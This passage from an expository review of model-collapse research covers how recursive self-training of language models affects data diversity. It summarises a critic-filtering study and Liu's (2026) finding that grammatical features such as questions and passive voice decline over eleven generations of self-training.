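The study does not show that accumulation helped. The team added back the earlier training sets only for the final model, and also made the critic stricter for that model, so any effect of accumulation cannot be separated from the effect of the stricter critic. As with TinyStories, the original data were model outputs.

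Like other measures of coverage, the count of different circumstances does not show which ones survived. The critic might favour ordinary circumstances over unusual ones, because it was trained on the majority votes of three crowdworkers. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that groups of people disagree about whether some circumstances make an action better or worse, and that the training data settled those disagreements by voting. If two of the three workers rejected a circumstance that only a religious minority would find relevant, the critic was trained to reject it too.

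### Gains and losses in the same texts

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) tracked grammar and style and found that features of the same texts can also move in opposite directions. Liu trained five models, from GPT-2 with 124 million parameters to one with 2.8 billion, each on its own outputs for eleven generations. Each generation produced 3,000 texts that replaced the previous ones, and no human text was added. These are some of the changes for GPT-2:

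| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connecting words such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" and "maybe" | +44% |
| Adverbial clauses | +2% |
| Relative clauses | −28% |
| Subjunctive constructions | −53% |
| Passive voice | −56% |
| Question marks | −92% |

Connecting words increased, which on its own would suggest that the texts were becoming more elaborate. Two standard measures of complexity, the depth of sentence structure and the variety of words, also rose. Yet questions almost vanished from the texts, and the model's perplexity on its own output fell from 41.2 to 13.1, meaning that the output became increasingly predictable to the model.

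Rarity was a poor predictor of decline. Liu argues that a feature fades faster the more nested grammatical relations it requires, because the model has to make several correct choices in a row to produce it. Across the five models, this grammatical depth had a correlation of 0.54 with the rate of decline, compared with 0.23 for initial frequency. In GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth was weaker and could have been due to chance. Exclamation marks are an exception, since they need no grammatical structure and still fell by 99%. Liu attributes this to their low initial frequency.

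The pattern did not appear when a model trained on human text instead. Liu reports that it held under other ways of sampling, including sampling from the model's unaltered probabilities, so sharpened sampling is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Whether a position survives may therefore depend on how people argue for it as well as on how many do. For example, someone who defends telling a dying patient the truth might ask, "If you were dying, would you not want to know?" That sentence uses a question and an imagined case, and both forms declined. A defence made of flat statements joined by "moreover" might last longer. Liu did not study arguments, so this is a guess.

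Most of the findings of stability or gain concern broad categories, such as moderate tweets, bags in general and the number of different moral circumstances. These can hold steady while something rare within them disappears, so the findings do not cancel the findings of loss. A decline in a narrow item shows directly that it was not protected, but it counts against protection by accumulation only if human data accumulated in the training loop. Among these experiments, only the one on senators' tweets meets that condition. In it, the extremes declined despite a steady supply of human tweets, under sampling settings that cut off unlikely words. No experiment measured a rare opinion under both accumulation and faithful sampling, the conditions in which the urn calculation predicts that its expected share would hold.
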